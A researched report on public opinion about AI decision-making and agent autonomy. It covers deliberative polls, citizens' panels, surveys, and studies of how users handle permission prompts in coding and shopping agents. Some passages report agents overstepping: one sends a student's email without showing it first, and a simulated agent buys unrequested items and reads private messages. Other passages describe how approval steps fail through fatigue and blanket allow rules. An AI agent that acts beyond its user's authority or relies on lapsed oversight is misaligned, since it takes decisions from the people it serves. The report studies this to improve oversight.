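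The lab presents the safeguards as a way to build trust "during this early phase" of agents, but the wearables forum gives some reason to think people will still want them later. Participants also rated the proposals for a future ten years away in which AI glasses are common. After deliberating, 82.6% of American participants wanted to direct each capture themselves in that future, close to the 85.5% who wanted this today, and support for glasses that act on their own was again only 16%. Many held these views even though they expected the technology to handle autonomy better by then. People may still become less cautious after using such devices for years, an experience that is hard to imagine in advance.

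The second industry-wide forum, planned for later in 2026, could show how opinion has changed. In July the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab scheduled an invitation-only symposium on why people do or do not adopt AI, and promised open reports and industry-wide recommendations from the wider effort. In late August the event's page, *Understanding AI Adoption*, still listed only the 2025 industry-wide forum among the lab's deliberations, so the second had probably not yet taken place.

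If the lab repeats some of the 2025 questions word for word, it can compare the answers people give before any briefing with those from a year earlier. New samples would make the comparison less precise, but it would still reveal a large shift in support for approval steps. The lab could also have participants rate several tasks, each with and without approval, and add a version in which the user cannot be reached. The ratings would show whether approval matters more as the risk rises, and what people want an agent to do when nobody answers.

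## Polls and citizens' panels on AI in public decisions

Since 2022, groups of ordinary people in Norway, the United States, England, Belgium and Switzerland have deliberated on AI in general, including systems that officials, doctors, courts or banks might use to decide about other people. Only some of their conclusions apply to personal agents, because the person who hands a decision to such a system is often not the person affected by it. A shopper chooses an agent and can drop it if it keeps buying the wrong shoes, whereas a prisoner whose parole depends on a computer's prediction did not choose the system and can't opt out.

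### Refugees, sick leave and parole in Norway

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll on three decisions that Norwegian authorities make about people: where to settle a refugee, whom to call to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and whom to release on parole. Arnesen, who led the project, explains that case managers in Norway still match refugees to municipalities by hand and assess parole themselves. Some other countries use controversial models to predict reoffending.

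The researchers randomly selected 24,001 residents and recruited 207 of them, less than 1%. Of these, 118 deliberated in June or September 2022, and 89 formed the control group. The deliberators had the usual briefing, group discussions and sessions with experts.

Norway keeps registers of its residents, so the researchers could compare participants with non-participants. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the two groups were similar in gender, income and country of birth. But 61% of participants had higher education, against 36% of non-participants, and 81% had voted in the 2021 national election, against 69%. Weighting the answers by age, gender and county hardly changed the results, but the weights did not include education, where the gap was widest, so this check offers limited reassurance.

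On the survey's seven-point scale, 1 means very strong opposition to using AI, 4 means neither support nor opposition, and 7 means very strong support.

| Decision | Deliberators | Controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 to 5.22 (+0.95) | 4.19 to 4.26 (+0.07) | +0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 to 5.17 (+0.86) | 4.00 to 4.06 (+0.06) | +0.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 to 4.49 (+0.90) | 3.49 to 3.42 (−0.07) | +0.97 |

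These are large effects. In the 2023 chatbot forum, the biggest effect in Germany was about 10% of the scale's full range. In Norway the effects were between 13% and 16%. The controls' answers barely changed, so almost all of the change was due to the event.

A regression based on slightly fewer answers gives 0.85 for sick leave, 0.94 for refugees and 1.00 for parole, each more than three standard errors from zero. (Judging from the averages, the supplement's regression table swaps the labels for refugees and parole.) The standard errors are approximate because the regression treats each person's two answers as coming from different people, which overstates the uncertainty, and ignores that people talked in groups, which understates it. But the researchers report only three questions on support and found a clear effect on all of them, so chance is a poor explanation.

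Parole remained the least popular of the three uses. Deliberators rated AI for parole about 0.7 points lower than AI for refugees or sick leave, both before and after the event. If their caution about parole had come mainly from not knowing the technology, it should have shrunk more than their caution about the other two uses.

It is harder to explain why parole is different. The stakes for the person concerned don't fully explain it. Being sent to the wrong town can affect a refugee for years, while an unnecessary meeting takes up an afternoon for someone on sick leave, yet participants ended up giving AI almost the same rating for both. Participants may have seen placing refugees as matching people to places, whereas parole requires predicting what one particular person will do. They may also have thought about their own risks, since few of them expected to be refugees or prisoners but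 anyone can become the victim of a prisoner released by mistake.

### More knowledge and more support

Arnesen and colleagues' main finding is that participants became more supportive after learning more about the three cases. They measured learning by asking people how well they knew each subject. Before the event, the average answer about AI was between "somewhat good" and "little" knowledge, nearer to "little". Afterwards it was nearer to "somewhat good", and nobody claimed very good knowledge or none. The control group's answers barely changed.

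People can feel better informed without being so. In the wearables forum, where Stanford set factual questions, participants learned the vocabulary of AI but still had only a vague idea of how the models work. The Norwegian averages can't show that knowledge caused the support. Both rose in the same people over the same period, which would also happen if a likeable expert had made them feel well informed and optimistic. A better test would check whether the participants who learned most also changed their views most, as Fishkin and Luskin did with earlier polls.

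The project behind the poll has followed Norwegian opinion on AI since 2018, and fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) summarises its other studies. One surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. Administrators reported knowing the most about AI and most supported using it to resettle refugees. Citizens reported knowing the least and were the most sceptical. Elected representatives' support fell between that of the other two groups.

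This fits the idea that knowledge leads to support, but administrators would also be handing work to the system, while citizens can more easily imagine being subject to its decisions. The deliberative poll suggests that this difference in position is not the whole explanation, since citizens became more favorable to AI while their position stayed the same. Refugees are in a different position from both groups, and neither study sampled them as a group.

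People may also accept a decision made with AI and still think less of the official who used it, which seven-point ratings of support for AI do not capture. In an experiment by König and Arnesen, 4,569 Norwegians read about public employees who did or did not use AI. They rated those who used it as less warm and less competent, and this made the decisions less acceptable to them. The effect was stronger for a teacher who used AI to help assess students than for an official who used it to divide money among schools. In another of the project's experiments, when officials used AI, people sometimes cared more about whether the officials were like themselves and less about their technical expertise.

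### What a poll on Colorado's proposals can measure

The national deliberation that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025 also concerned systems that make decisions about people. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, along with consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. Developers build the systems, and deployers, such as landlords or employers, use them on other people.

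Notice, explanation and human review help the affected person in different ways. Suppose a scoring system rejects a woman's application for a flat. She learns from the notice that software was involved, and may then wonder whether it had her details right. She might learn from an explanation that it counted a debt belonging to someone with the same name. A human reviewer can correct the mistake and change the result.

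Each protection is worth less without the others. If the woman can ask for a review but doesn't know why she failed, she can only repeat that she is a good tenant, and she can't act on an explanation if there is no review. When people rate the three protections separately in a survey, some of the support for human review will come from people who assume that an explanation comes with it. A legislator who then keeps the review but drops the explanation to save businesses money may produce something few of those people wanted.

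The poll's national sample can also detect much smaller effects than its Colorado sample. Suppose people's changes of opinion on a 0 to 10 scale vary as much as in the earlier calculation. With 202 deliberators and 273 controls, the standard error of the national effect is about 0.23, so an effect has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant. Colorado had only 52 deliberators and 67 controls, so the standard error is about 0.46 and an effect has to reach about 0.9, which is close to the largest effect Chang and colleagues found in Germany.

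Failing to find an effect in the Colorado sample would therefore be very weak evidence that there is none. A statistically significant effect would probably be exaggerated, because only an unusually large estimate could reach significance in such a small sample. Even a simple percentage from 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Legislators in Denver may get a better idea of what Coloradans would think from the national sample, provided Coloradans don't differ much from other Americans on these questions.

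### Three panels that wrote their own recommendations

The People's Panel on AI, which met in England in the autumn of 2023, had to write its own proposals rather than respond to ones already drafted, as people do in a poll on a bill. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that the panel's members came from across England and spent a week questioning experts, talking about their own experience, going to events at the AI Fringe and following news from the British government's AI Safety Summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI, with citizens taking part.

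The panel also wanted to keep AI out of some areas, including court decisions and critical roles such as judge and juror, according to the summary in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023). This is stricter than the Norwegian poll, where deliberators ended up slightly in favour of AI for parole. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone could want a model to help a case manager with parole and still oppose replacing a judge with one.

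Belgium's foreign ministry convened a larger panel during the country's EU presidency. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian presidency reports that the organisers sent letters to 16,200 randomly selected people and received 1,170 positive replies. They drew 60 members from these replies, and the panel met for three weekends between February and April 2024. Half of the letters went to people in less favourable economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. The organisers also deliberately favoured young people, many of whom were about to vote in their first European election. They paid each member €320 and arranged childcare, and only three members dropped out. About 47% of members had higher education, against a target of 41%, which was a smaller gap than in Norway.

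The organisers asked three very broad questions: how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what Europe should concentrate on over the next five years. Members chose the subjects within these questions. The organisers asked for a vision rather than detailed recommendations, because detailed technical advice might soon be out of date.

The last of the resulting text's nine key messages calls for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part when a system makes or prepares a decision. The panel wanted people involved throughout, not just given the last word, so that they could explain or intervene. It thought this particularly important where the risk is high, as with a diagnosis or a loan, or where AI is used without the affected person's explicit consent. In medicine, the members were willing to use AI for information but didn't want it to prescribe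 drugs or make decisions by itself. Almost everyone approved every message. One member abstained on the ninth, although he agreed with it, because he felt he had been able to take very little part in the debate.

In French-speaking Switzerland, the AI centre of EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to host a citizens' assembly over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to come for all four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 members. The weighting reduced the share with a university-level education from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the assembly.

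The members sorted their concerns into eight clusters, narrowed these to five issues and wrote 20 proposals, by the centre's count. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit whether AI follows ethical rules. They also wanted to tax or charge AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses. They settled disagreements by vote, but the final report includes only the winning texts, without vote tallies.

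In the preamble, the members ask for limits on AI's autonomous decision-making, although none of the five issues was about how far AI should act on its own. The organisers based the preamble on remarks that members made spontaneously at the end. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", the members object to AI making decisions in their place and urge that everyone remain free to choose whether to use AI.

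### What people mean by human oversight

The Norwegian questions on support did not specify what human oversight there would be. Participants rated whether the authorities should open up the use of AI "when deciding who should be paroled from prison", and similarly for the other cases. Two people who agreed completely on how parole should work could give very different ratings, if one supported the use of AI because she pictured a case manager who reads a prediction and then makes up her own mind, and the other opposed it because he pictured a computer deciding who stays in prison.

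A poll can avoid this by listing human review as a separate proposal, as a poll on a bill like Colorado's naturally would. Researchers can then measure how strongly people support it and whether deliberation changes that support. But listing it also introduces the idea to every participant. Someone who had never thought about human review can still rate it 9 out of 10, because it sounds sensible and they give up nothing by supporting it in a questionnaire.

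Panel members in all three countries brought up human control themselves and used some of their limited time to discuss it, though the panels had different organisers and agendas. This is fairly good evidence that human control matters to people when nobody gives them a list of options to choose from. It doesn't show how many people in each country would agree, or what they would give up for it.

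The Belgian members did not raise human control entirely unprompted. "Human in the loop" is an expert's phrase, and the members had heard a presentation on the EU's AI Act. Their own text acknowledges that the principle is already part of the rules. Human control was not among the eight themes they drew up for themselves in the first weekend, which ranged from climate to defence. They may well have had the worry before the panel and learned the experts' phrase for it there.

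Engineers and lawyers usually use "human in the loop" to mean that a person can check or stop a system. The Belgian panel connected the phrase to a fear that human contact would disappear, and wanted patients to be sure of time with their doctor. Elsewhere in the panel's text, "every human in the loop" appears next to "leave no-one behind", so the panel also seems to have meant that AI should not shut anyone out of society. The members' reasons for wanting a person involved lead to quite different safeguards.

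| Why the panel wanted a person involved | What would meet the wish | Would a final sign-off be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for mistakes | A named person with responsibility for the decision | Possibly, if the person had a real chance to refuse |
| A doctor who knows the patient may notice what AI overlooks | The doctor examines the patient before relying on the AI | Only if the doctor has looked independently |
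| People accept a decision more readily if they understand it | Someone who can explain how and why it came about | No |
| People need human contact | Time with the doctor or official | No |

People who hold any one of these views would probably support a survey proposal such as "a human should review important decisions". The percentage in favour would not show that a signature at the end of the process satisfies only some of them. A poll could separate them by asking about each reason, but only if its organisers already knew the reasons. Engineers writing a questionnaire seem most likely to omit the wish for contact.

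The panel's near-unanimity has a similar problem. The message on medicine includes both the view that AI could miss what a family doctor would notice and the view of "some citizens" that it could make diagnoses more objective and correct for doctors' mistakes. Almost everyone could approve a text that included both views. A survey would have shown how many of the 60 held each one.

The Belgian text also makes an exception for war. The members could accept a decision by a machine if people had a say in the input phase and controlled the data it used, but they insisted that humans remain responsible for the outcome. They wanted people involved throughout a loan decision, whereas in defence they were prepared to move human control to an earlier stage. The closest equivalent in shopping is AP2's procedure for an absent user, who sets the limits beforehand.

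### The influence of hosts and experts

Panel members write their own text, but they do so after several days with experts whom the organisers chose. At the Swiss panel, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center introduced AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. The centre also organised and hosted the panel and was one of its two funders. In one proposal, the members called for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example, and in another they called for more research in general.

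This looks like the hosts' influence, but a Swiss assembly held in a town hall might have asked for the same money. In the questionnaire before the assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies such as Google and OpenAI. To test for the hosts' influence, an organiser would need to run a second assembly with different hosts and compare the proposals.

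In the exit survey, members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11 and that of the facilitators at 10.1. These scores are useful evidence about the facilitators' neutrality, since people notice when someone cuts them off or rewrites their sentence. The organisers also edited the final wording live on a large screen, where everyone could object. The scores are much weaker evidence about the experts' neutrality, because listeners new to a subject cannot easily notice what a speaker has left out.

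The organisers of Belgium's panel tried to reduce experts' influence by starting with members' own thoughts and feelings about AI, then having speakers respond to the points members had raised. But before most of the discussion, members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications and talked to the presenters. During the last weekend, a group of experts criticised the draft, and members then revised it. An oversight committee could send observers to the sessions.

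The organisers also kept the technical workings of AI out of the discussions, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". This suits questions about values, but it left the panel without a good way to judge whether human oversight would work. Whether a doctor will catch a system's mistakes or just sign what it proposes depends partly on how the system fails and how it presents its results.

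However, its main argument does not depend on this. In the chapter on research, the members write that AI doesn't get tired and makes fewer errors. They still want a doctor to make the final decision, because "people can be held accountable". This reason applies even if the doctor never improves on the machine's diagnosis. It fails only if the doctor is accountable in name alone, as when a hospital expects her to approve a hundred results an hour.

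In both countries, members had a better opinion of AI at the end than at the start. The Belgians' average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers report the increase in trust as 26%, but 1.2 points is 46% of the starting score. Swiss members also reported a significantly more favourable view. Neither panel had a control group, but the Norwegian control group's views were stable, so the large change in Belgium is unlikely to reflect only a wider shift in opinion.

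The Belgians asked for more human involvement even as their trust in AI grew. People can think well of a technology and still want someone to be accountable for what it does. The safeguards may be part of why the Belgians trust AI, since their text makes trust in medical AI conditional on doctors taking part. Growing trust in AI among panel members or poll respondents is therefore a poor reason to remove an approval step.

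### Delegating and being decided upon

Human approval protects people differently at a checkout and at a parole board. A shopper who approves her own basket loses money if it is wrong, so she has a reason to check it. A case manager who approves a prediction about a prisoner doesn't bear the consequences if it is wrong. If he refuses parole because the model rates the prisoner as dangerous, nobody will ever learn whether the prisoner would have behaved well. If he overrules the model and the prisoner reoffends, he can be blamed. He therefore has good reasons to follow the model, while the prisoner, who has the strongest reason to check the prediction, cannot approve or reject it.

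For this reason, the affected person needs protections that a shopper can often do without. The shopper knows she is using an agent and can refuse to go on. The woman who applied for a flat needs notice because she would not otherwise know that a system had judged her, and she needs an explanation and a review because she cannot refuse. The Belgian panel recognised this when it put the most weight on human involvement in cases where people had not consented.

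Responsibility is also different when an agent acts for a user. The Belgian panel asked for a person who decides and can be held accountable, and they had in mind a doctor, who has training and a duty to the patient. When an agent buys something, the only person available is the user. A company could technically meet the panel's demand by making the user approve everything, then blame the user when something goes wrong, even though the safeguard was meant to protect them. The panels' support for human responsibility is therefore weak evidence on whether users should be responsible for what their own agents do.

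The size of the Norwegian effect doesn't carry over to agents either. Participants were rating what public authorities should do with AI, mainly in decisions about other people. Someone who becomes more willing to let an algorithm suggest a town for a refugee won't necessarily be more willing to let an agent spend his own savings. The pattern of change may be more transferable. Support rose when people looked at specific decisions rather than "AI" in general, though the gap between parole and the other two uses remained. A developer who wants people's views on agents would do well to describe particular tasks.

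Other findings apply to agents fairly directly. The demand for involvement throughout a decision suggests that asking for the user's approval only at the end may not be enough. By the time a shopping agent presents a basket, it has already ruled out hundreds of products that the user never saw and so can't approve or reject. An explanation of the agent's choice would help the shopper as it helps the patient. People could also gradually lose the freedom not to use AI, which the Swiss wanted to keep, for instance if shops closed their phone lines because most customers had an agent to deal with the website.

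Personal agents can also put people in either situation. A landlord might ask his own AI assistant to read 80 applications for a flat and suggest five people to meet. He can inspect the list and he approves each invitation, which is all he needs by the standards of the industry-wide forum. The other 75 applicants are in the same position as the people in the Norwegian cases, except that no public authority is involved and they may never find out that an agent read their letters. Settings that the landlord controls can't protect them, so a forum on agents that recruits people only as future users will miss half of the question unless it also has them discuss the case from the applicants' side.

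## Surveys and studies of use, without deliberation

People who set up an AI agent decide what it may do without a briefing or a panel of experts, so surveys and records of use come closer to their situation than a deliberation does. In surveys, large majorities want agents to ask before they act. But in records of use, which so far come mostly from programmers, people approve almost everything an agent asks for and often tell it to stop asking.

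### Eight in ten want agents to ask

In the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked more than a thousand people how AI should behave in high-stakes tasks such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising a family's logistics. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting, even if that makes them slower. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three quarters considered automatic refunds very important when AI causes a financial mistake, and most held the builders of AI primarily accountable, rather than users or regulators. This round is a better source on refunds and liability than the published summaries of the industry-wide forum.

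The question about permission included a drawback, though "slower" may suggest a pause of a few seconds rather than frequent interruptions. Few people would turn down a refund or human help with no drawback attached, so the figures for those are less surprising. Participants had also rarely let AI handle their money, so most were predicting how they would feel about requests they had never received.

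The project's post on the sixth round doesn't describe how participants were recruited, and one reader asked about this in the comments. For the ninth round, on AI and democracy, the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,103 people in 69 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were mostly urban and digitally engaged, and 67% were under 35. The organisation calls the exercise a structured global dialogue rather than a nationally representative poll, because it did not aim for precise results for each country. Each country had 16 participants on average, and a percentage from 16 people has a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

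If the sixth round's participants were recruited in the same way, the "eight in ten" figure applies to young people who are used to AI. The general public might want permission requests even more, since people with less experience of AI tend to delegate less to it.

The ninth round also suggests that some of the reluctance to let AI decide comes from a wish to decide for oneself. When the organisers asked how participants would most like their community's decisions handled, 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and only 8.4% chose a human doing so. About half wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. Only 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, though 26.6% would let it represent their arguments. People may be more willing to delegate shopping than politics, but if a survey asks only about AI, a wish to decide for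 oneself can look like distrust of the technology.

### What people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of an agent, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen use from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The same people rated all nine areas, so differences between areas do not come from differences in who answered. Each use received fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few to rank individual uses.

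Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, followed by learning (2.26), household management (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). Work, physical health and creative work averaged just below 2, and mental health was much lower, at 1.51. The average for finance doesn't show how divided the ratings were. In 17.0% of them, respondents wanted to hand over the entire task, the third-highest share of any area, and in 18.7% they wanted to hand over none of it, the second-highest.

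Wheeler and colleagues then examined what predicts how much automation respondents want, holding their other answers constant. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor, with each extra point on a five-point scale adding 0.47 points to the automation wanted. Having already used AI for the task added 0.16 points, and each extra point of expected savings added 0.07. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling subtracted 0.08. Moving from the lowest to the highest score therefore makes a difference of about 1.9 points for trust and 0.3 points for this worry.

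These figures are correlations and don't establish causes. Respondents rated their trust and their wish for automation in the same sitting, and a strong wish to hand off a chore may have led some to report more trust. Worry about privacy was highest for mental health and finance, but it didn't predict the wish for automation once the model included the other answers. This seems to contradict the industry-wide forum, where safeguards for privacy or user control made people more open to risky uses. But if worry about privacy makes people trust the agent less, the model will attribute that effect to trust.

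Approval steps cannot resolve the worry about fulfilment. A woman who enjoys planning her holidays loses that pleasure when an agent plans them, even if she approves every booking.

Respondents who wanted any automation described in their own words how the AI should work. In 48.0% of the 2,156 usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task itself, and in 66.2% they asked for help or collaboration; some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept approval, choice or the final say for themselves, like the respondent who wanted an agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This share may be far below eight in ten partly because many of the 45 uses were low-risk and some people may take approval for granted, but the gap also suggests that the wish for approval often appears only when a questionnaire brings it up.

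The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Wheeler and colleagues recruited first through their own networks and then through Prolific, and accepted only people who had used AI. More than half used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI. The ranking of areas may well hold for other Americans, but their averages would probably be lower.

### Polls on the pace of AI

In 2026, national pollsters in the United States asked the broader question of whether AI is moving too fast. Hendrix gives the wording of five polls.

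| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
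| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac polls taken about a week apart both asked what companies should do, but their totals for stopping or slowing down differ by 22 points. News during that week may explain some of the difference, and so may the wording. Quinnipiac gave a reason and an end date for the pause, and people agree more readily to stop something until someone has checked it than to stop it altogether. The wording may also affect how partisan the answers look. In the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down, while in the three other polls that break down results by party, between 54% and 59% of Republicans thought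 AI was moving too fast.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll for his new organisation, so he had no obvious reason to play the issue down.

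None of these questions is about what an agent may do for its user. Whether someone wants laboratories to slow down or speed up does not show whether they would let an agent book a train without approving the fare. The polls therefore do not show public support for approval steps, as a developer might claim, or opposition to agents, as a critic might.

### Twenty students and one email

People who have used an agent can judge it from experience. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech carried out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Emailing a professor scored 4.65. Finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking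 which file to submit as an assignment all scored between 2.40 and 2.85.

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students raised this when asked what had been confusing or risky. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret what the agent did without their authority, even when it did the task well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

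The student's reason was that he or she might have wanted to add or leave out some context. This is a worry about the content, although it resembles the view that nobody should act in a person's name without asking, however good the result. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others. Some of the regret may be ordinary concern about mistakes that the students had no chance to catch.

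Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. They point to the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval. However, the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it, so there was hardly anything to approve. The study better supports a distinction between advice and action than one between reversible and irreversible actions, and the researchers warn that the two tasks differ in several ways.

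An email to a professor is neither medical nor financial, so a developer could easily class it as low-risk. Communication was also among the areas that Wheeler's respondents were happiest to automate. The two results are compatible if people want an agent to write the whole message but want to send it themselves. A question about how much of a task AI should do cannot detect that preference, because sending is almost none of the work.

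The students used a test account for about 45 minutes and sent one email each, so they could not find out how they would feel about previews after seeing them for several months.

### What happens when agents keep asking

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, has long asked its users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

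Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interruptions partly support this, but users do not always interrupt to supervise. In a sample of 500,000, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came from users who had got enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

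The figures also depend on which users stayed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent, or could not stand its questions, had probably stopped using it long before. Even these heavy users approved everything automatically in fewer than half of their sessions.

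In August Anthropic published further figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission requests, and 62% had switched the requests off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Anthropic was announcing that an automated check would replace these requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

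If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether people read requests carefully. Anthropic tested how people respond to harmful requests by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on code and replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

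The testers had little to lose in a test environment, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The fall from 17% to 5% could also be exaggerated if people who click quickly get through more requests and so make up more of the late group. Still, the result gives some idea of how much less effective an approval step can be in practice.

A shopper loses £80 on each wrong purchase, puts the nuisance of each approval at £1, and has an agent that gets one purchase in twenty wrong. If she catches a share *c* of the wrong purchases, the approval step is worth £80 × 0.05 × *c*, or £4 × *c*, per purchase, so she has to catch at least a quarter of them to justify the £1 of nuisance. The step would be worth 68p if she were as attentive as the testers were early in a session, and 20p if she were as attentive as they were after 50 requests. She may well do better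 than they did, because a basket of shoes is easier to read than a shell command and she would see one request per purchase instead of dozens an hour. But it would be unsafe to assume that she would catch four mistakes in five, as the shopper in the earlier example believed.

### "Ask me first", and then yes

The testers had never said they wanted to approve anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares people's stated wishes with their own later decisions. Its 113 American participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

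One group of participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, about the share one would expect from the Global Dialogues. The agent then asked them about 199 unrequested actions, and they approved 133, or 67%. Another group set no rules, decided on all 18 actions one by one, and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Both groups reported feeling very much in control.

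The comparison between the groups is not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. But even 40% is a lot after eighteen decisions on plain-language requests in a session of about eleven minutes, which is hardly enough to tire anyone.

Some participants may have wanted what they approved. In the group without rules, 30 of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller could easily want. The group approved 32% of the other unrequested actions. Someone who says "ask me first" may want to make the decision themselves and then decide in favour. In that case the approval step has worked, even though a researcher counts the result as overreach.

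### Earned trust, fatigue or a bad screen

No study has followed the same people from a survey about approval steps through months of using them. The closest evidence comes from software practitioners' own accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. So some people do keep the approval steps they say they want, although some who keep them stop reading the requests.

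If people relaxed because the agent had earned their trust, they would relax most where it had proved reliable and stay alert where a mistake would be serious. People's accounts of their own behaviour fit this. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Anthropic's records suggest that people are less careful in practice. By June 2026, about half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything, so the people who write them have probably trusted the agent with more than they realise.

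Fatigue would make people pay less attention as requests accumulate, whatever the requests contain. The testers' results fit this, and so does a complaint by one of Salerno's interviewees that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a new permission system, 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of the request. But the testers may also have stopped looking because fifty harmless requests had reassured them. That trust would have been misplaced, since they let the dangerous command through. An experiment could separate fatigue from trust by giving some testers a rest, which should relieve the fatigue but not reduce the trust.

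The third possibility is that people stop reading because the request tells them so little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews existing designs and finds that most requests in actual products are just a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a request to run a script approves whatever the script contains. Because these reports include only cases that went wrong, they show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

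Better interfaces seem to change what people approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan just to get a revised one, but they can at least see what they are rejecting. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited-scope permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface made them easy to choose.

Poor requests and fatigue probably reinforce each other, because people soon learn to skip questions they cannot answer. Together they explain the missed commands and over-broad rules better than earned trust does. Earned trust may explain more of the shift to automatic approval among programmers, who can test the agent's work afterwards and undo much of it. Users in other settings can undo some actions, such as a shoe purchase, but they cannot take back an email the agent has sent to a professor.

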